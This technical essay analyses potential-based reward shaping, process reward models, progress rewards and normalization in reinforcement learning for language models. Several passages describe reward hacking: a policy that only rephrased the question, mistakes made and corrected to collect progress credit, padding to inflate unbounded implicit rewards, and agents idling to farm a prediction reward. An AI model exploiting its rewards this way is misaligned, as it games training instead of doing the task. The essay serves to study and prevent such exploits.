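If step rewards are potential differences, with γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, each response's total reward is its outcome reward minus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. A model therefore can't farm the step rewards. The policy that maximises the outcome reward also stays optimal, so the step rewards can only change how quickly and reliably training reaches it.

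### The potential as a baseline

From a prefix s onward, the remaining shaping rewards add up to the terminal potential, which is zero, minus Φ(s). If R is the outcome reward, the return-to-go is

R − Φ(s)

Φ(s) depends only on what the model has already written, so it is the same for every continuation. It acts as a baseline with a separate value for each step.

The five-step wrong solution had an estimated chance of success of 0.3 at the prompt and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 after the steps. The returns-to-go are −0.3, −0.5, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.2. The faulty fourth step gets the largest penalty because the estimated chance of success was highest just before it. The outcome reward alone would give all five steps the same value.

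This changes individual updates but not their average. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves this for policy-gradient methods, which directly raise or lower the probabilities of the steps a model has sampled. The probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1, so they can't all rise. Subtracting the same number from the return of every next step therefore doesn't change the average update, however inaccurate that number is.

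A baseline does affect the noise around the average. The average squared return-to-go is a rough measure of that noise, for example when the model has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer from some prefix.

| Φ(s) | Average squared return-to-go |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 (accurate) | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |

An accurate potential removes a fifth of the noise, but one more than twice the true chance of success adds noise. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) derives a similar condition and warns that the best policy's value can be a poor baseline for a mediocre policy early in training. A PRM trained on a much stronger model's completions could cause the same problem.

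If training applies each response's whole return to all its tokens, as GRPO commonly does, even the noise stays the same, because subtracting the group's average removes the shared −Φ(s₀). *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that this still holds after dividing by the group's standard deviation. The developer would use extra compute to run a PRM on every step and get exactly the same update as from the outcome reward alone.

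### The potential as a starting value

Other algorithms learn a value for each action. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table of these values and moves each one towards the reward plus the best value available in the next state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping such a learner has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to its starting values and leaving the rewards unchanged.

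Suppose two neighbouring states have potentials of 0.5 and 0.8, the move between them earns no reward of its own, and γ = 1. A shaped learner with starting values of zero gets 0.3 for the move, so its error is 0.3. An unshaped learner with starting values of 0.5 and 0.8 gets no reward, but its error is also 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Both make the same correction, and by induction they keep doing so as long as they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on differences between the action values in a state, as they do in most common methods.

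*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the proof covers learners that store a separate value for each state and action. A neural network has no table of values to fill in, so shaping may still be the easier way to supply the information. PPO trains a value network alongside the policy, and when λ is below 1, its advantage estimates rely on that network's predictions. An accurate potential can stand in for those predictions while they are still poor, but the benefit fades as the network learns.

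The ideal potential for each state is the return the best policy could achieve from it. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, point out that with this potential, the best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one. The agent could recognise a mistake immediately instead of waiting for the end of the episode.

Even this potential can fail to speed up learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* tested it on a 25-by-25 grid. Q-learning converged quickly when its starting values were 0, but did not converge within 100,000 training steps when they were −1 or 1. When the values start too high, untried actions keep looking better than good ones, and when they start too low, a bad action can look good because the agent tried it first.

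The scale of the potential matters because the last step subtracts it. With a goal reward of 1 and starting values of zero, entering the goal gives a reward of 1 − Φ(s), and ending anywhere else gives −Φ(s). The first is positive and the second negative only if the potential is between 0 and 1. A PRM's estimate of the chance of success is already in this range.

The offset, a constant added to all non-terminal potentials, can compensate for badly chosen starting values or a constant reward per step. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 point per time step, the paper's best results came from an offset that cancelled this loss. On the grid with the same loss per step, the recommended offset worked less reliably. It created large positive rewards at the end of episodes, including those cut off by the time limit, and in some runs the agent kept returning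 to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

These offsets work only when γ is below 1. Without discounting, a constant cancels out of every reward between the first and last steps. Most language-model training doesn't use discounting, so the offset can't correct the intermediate rewards there.

### When should a designer keep the objective?

An invariant reward is most useful when a task has a reliable outcome check but an unreliable scorer. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) studies this combination in simulated robot tasks. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images and judges which is closer to the goal. The method trains a potential on these judgements, limits it to 0.9 and sets it to zero at the end. Inaccurate judgements should then reduce the gain in learning speed without making the best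 policy worse. The paper reports faster learning in its experiments.

But the guarantee concerns the best policy, which training may never reach. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested three methods that preserve the best policy on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. None of them beat a plain bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, even though that bonus can change the best policy. The paper's own method did better by adjusting the bonus only where it would change which action is best. Preserving the best policy doesn't require the total bonus to be the same for every action, and imposing that requirement seems to have deprived the agent of useful guidance in this game.

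### When should a designer change it?

Two responses can reach the same right answer, one by a sound derivation and the other through two sign errors that cancel out. The outcome reward gives both 1, so with an invariant step reward both have a return of 1 − Φ(s₀), however the PRM scores their steps. Training may still favor sound methods in the long run because they succeed on more problems, but the step reward does not add to that preference.

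A designer who wants the model to prefer the sound derivation has to change the objective. Changing it makes sense when people will rely on the reasoning itself, as in a proof, or when guessing often works, as in a multiple-choice test. The change also makes the scorer's mistakes matter. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge a PRM by its effect on what the policy learns, which is the right test for a reward meant to change behaviour.

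One option is to give each response a single quality score q between 0 and 1 and use it to adjust the reward for a right answer:

R × (1 + βq)

With β = 0.2, a wrong answer gets 0, a lucky correct answer with q = 0 gets 1, and a sound one with q = 1 gets 1.2. By using this reward, the designer accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for quality. A policy that is right 80% of the time with an average q of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.88, while one that is right 75% of the time with an average q of 0.9 has 0.885.

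The possible loss of accuracy is limited, even if the scorer is useless. If the best achievable accuracy is p, the policy with the highest expected reward under this formula must be right at least p/(1 + β) of the time. With β = 0.2, accuracy can fall from 90% to 75% at worst, or from 10% to about 8%. Adding βq to the reward for every response, right or wrong, only guarantees an accuracy of at least p − β. If the best achievable accuracy is 10%, a policy that is never right could then have the highest reward.

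Adding steps can't raise the quality score without limit, but the score can still favour padding or very short solutions, depending on how the designer calculates it, so length needs its own control. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares adding a length term to the reward with multiplying the reward by it. If the term is added, a model can gain by changing the length of its responses without learning anything about the task. Multiplying gives the term little effect while rewards are low and more as the model improves.

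A hard threshold is cruder. The same paper reports that a 4K truncation threshold cut average length on one benchmark from 12,885 to 3,419 tokens, but the score fell from 41.0 to 32.5. On another benchmark, where responses were already shorter, the score fell only from 87.2 to 86.5.

### Rewarding progress

Progress rewards seem able to favour good steps without giving up cancellation. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward a step for how much it raises the chance that a second policy, the *prover*, would reach the right answer from there. Restating the question earns nothing if the prover's chance stays the same. When they instead rewarded that chance itself, using a strong prover, the trained model only rephrased the question. A strong prover can succeed after any number of rephrasings, so each one scores highly.

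In text, a step leads to exactly one new prefix, so the changes in the prover's chance cancel when added up. If the last estimate equals the true outcome R, the sum is R minus the prover's chance at the prompt, V₀. With a weight of α on progress, the whole return is

R + α(R − V₀) = (1 + α)R − αV₀

This is the outcome reward multiplied by a positive number, minus a constant. It therefore gives a correct answer the same reward whether the derivation was sound or lucky.

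To update each step, Setlur and colleagues combine the model's own chance of success after the step with that step's progress. Unlike the full return, this leaves out the progress of later steps. Suppose one step raises the prover's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9 but leaves the model with a chance of 0.2. Another raises the prover's chance only to 0.5 but leaves the model with a chance of 0.4. With α = 1, the first step gets 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and the second gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The update therefore favours the first step, even though it is the worse choice unless the model can learn to finish from there.

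This effect depends on the prover being a different policy from the model. If the prover is the model itself, rewarding progress only scales the outcome update by a positive factor and adds a baseline. The prover also has to distinguish good steps from bad ones. The table compares a step after which the model succeeds 10% of the time with one after which it succeeds 20% of the time. The prover makes K attempts and keeps a right answer if it finds one.

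| Attempts (K) | Chance after the first step | Chance after the second step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A moderately strong prover is best at distinguishing good steps from bad ones, while a very strong one succeeds after almost any step. In training runs with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the smaller model was the better prover for both. Setlur and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 7% over outcome rewards and 5 to 6 times better sample efficiency.

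A step reward can beat an outcome reward after the same number of updates and still do worse with the same compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each response at five fixed points and had the model finish it four times from each cut. They credited the text between cuts with the change in success rate. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this step reward beat the outcome reward by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the extra completions used 91% of all generated tokens, so with equal tokens the step reward allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for the outcome reward, and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind.

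Singh and colleagues used the model as its own prover. In that case progress shouldn't change the average update, so their result doesn't refute the argument for a separate prover. Setlur and colleagues also train a verifier in advance to predict progress, which avoids sampling completions during the run. A fair comparison would include the compute used to train that verifier.

A strong progress signal can also reduce accuracy without any padding. In a separate experiment by Singh and colleagues, a weight of 5 on the step credit lowered accuracy from 25% to 12%, while response length stayed within 1% of that in the low-weight runs. The credit still pointed in a useful direction according to their gradient test, so they suggest that training optimised it too hard.

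Learned estimates also bring back two problems. The model can gain by ending with text that the verifier overrates, unless the verified outcome replaces the last estimate. It can also gain from extra steps if one network supplies the estimates added on arrival, another supplies those subtracted on departure, and the first network's estimates are higher on average.

Rewarding only positive changes is worse, because it restores the incentive that led to the bicycle riding in circles. A model could make a mistake that lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 0.5, correct it and collect 0.2. Repeating this five times would earn as much as a right answer. Filler would also earn an average of 0.025 per step if noise were equally likely to move the estimate up or down by 0.05.

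### Implicit step rewards

Another approach gets step rewards from outcome labels alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model to act as a reward model and compares its token probabilities with those of a fixed reference model. Each token's reward is

β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under the reference model)

A token gets a positive reward if the reward model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. Training adds up the rewards of all the tokens in a response and passes the total through a *sigmoid*, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the reward model to move this value closer to 1 if the answer was right and closer to 0 if it was wrong.

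*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduced PRIME, which uses such rewards in reinforcement learning. *rePIRL* (2026) writes PRIME's step reward as the difference between two running totals. The running total is therefore a potential that starts at zero, and the intermediate totals cancel when the step rewards are added up. But the last total stays in the return, and unlike a success probability, it has no upper limit.

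The sigmoid hides the problem during training because it maps a total of 5 to 0.993 and a total of 10 to 0.99995. Both count as almost certainly right, so training does little to correct either. But when the total itself is the reward, 10 is worth twice as much as 5. If tokens average 0.005 each, a response can get from 5 to 10 by growing from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

Whether a longer response gets more total reward depends on what the policy writes. For text drawn from the reward model's distribution, the average log-ratio at each token is never negative, so a policy that imitates that distribution can gain by writing more. Text closer to the reference model's distribution tends to have negative rewards, which favours stopping early.

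PRIME has some protection against this. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it updates the reward model during training and adds an outcome reward. New outcome labels can correct high scores for long wrong responses, but they do much less to lower the scores of long correct ones, because those scores already match the labels.

Cui and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.1% on reasoning benchmarks over the model before reinforcement learning. That figure includes any gain from the outcome reward, so it doesn't show how much the step rewards helped. Singh and colleagues found that a log-ratio reward "in the style of PRIME" had almost no alignment with the direction that improves accuracy. They used it as a control and compared the policy with its reference instead of training a separate reward model, so their result doesn't test PRIME itself.

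A designer could make the reward invariant by applying the sigmoid to each running total, using the result as the potential and setting it to zero at the end. That potential might not be a good baseline, though, because training fits the scores of complete responses and the method then scores prefixes, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends implicit rewards to agents by training on pairs of attempts. Its totals are also unbounded, since the training objective depends only on the difference between the two attempts' totals.

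### How normalisation can undo the cancellation

Step rewards that are correct potential differences can still become farmable if the training code normalises them before adding them up. Suppose two wrong responses have 5 and 15 steps, the prompt's potential is 0.3 and the terminal potential is zero. Each response's shaping rewards add up to −0.3. The average over all 20 steps is −0.6/20, or −0.03, and subtracting it adds 0.03 to each step. The totals become −0.15 for the short response and +0.15 for the long one, so training now favours extra steps.

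Setting the prompt's potential to zero prevents this error, because each response's shaping rewards then add up to zero and their average is also zero. A more general solution is to add up the rewards within each response and then normalise only the totals.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second problem. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) demonstrates it with agents that perform simulated household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next and received 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. These rewards could add at most 0.1 to an episode's return, while success added 10. Yet every run that kept this reward and the usual normalisation collapsed or, in one simple environment, failed to make progress. In the household tasks, the agents predicted almost perfectly but almost never completed the task.

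The training code treated every step as a separate sample and standardised the step rewards across the group. When all attempts fail, they all get the same task reward, so small changes in the prediction score can account for most of the remaining variation. If those changes are ±0.01, dividing by their standard deviation turns them into ±1. Making the reward ten times smaller doesn't change the standardised values, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Wang tested weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less.

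Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of training without the prediction reward. This is strong evidence that the division caused the drop, though it comes from a single preprint and an unusual potential. The score measured the agent's own predictions, which the agent could improve by staying where nothing changed, so the 1999 theorem did not apply. But the scaling argument holds for any small step reward in a group with equal outcomes.

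Some current methods use similar normalisation. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) standardises process rewards over all steps of all attempts, then adds them to the outcome advantage with a fixed weight. The weight controls the typical size of the added rewards, but if the steps' original rewards differ only slightly, standardising enlarges those differences until they count as much as large ones would.

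Leaving out groups with equal outcomes removes the most dangerous cases, provided that the filter uses the outcome alone. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes training code that can filter on the combined reward instead. A group in which every attempt failed then passes the filter because its step rewards differ. In Wang's experiments, skipping groups with equal outcomes prevented only part of the damage, and performance was still 9.9 points below the baseline.

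Normalising whole returns is safer but not neutral. If the potential isn't zero at the end, two wrong responses in a group of two, with final scores of 0.30 and 0.31, still receive advantages of about −1 and +1. With zero terminal potential, all failures have the same return, so a group of only failures produces no update. Even then, dividing by the standard deviation gives some prompts more weight than others, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the average GRPO update therefore generally differs from the gradient of the original objective. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, the standard deviation of the outcome is about 0.22, against 0.5 for one it solves half the time. The harder problem's reward differences therefore count about 2.3 times as much, with or without step rewards.
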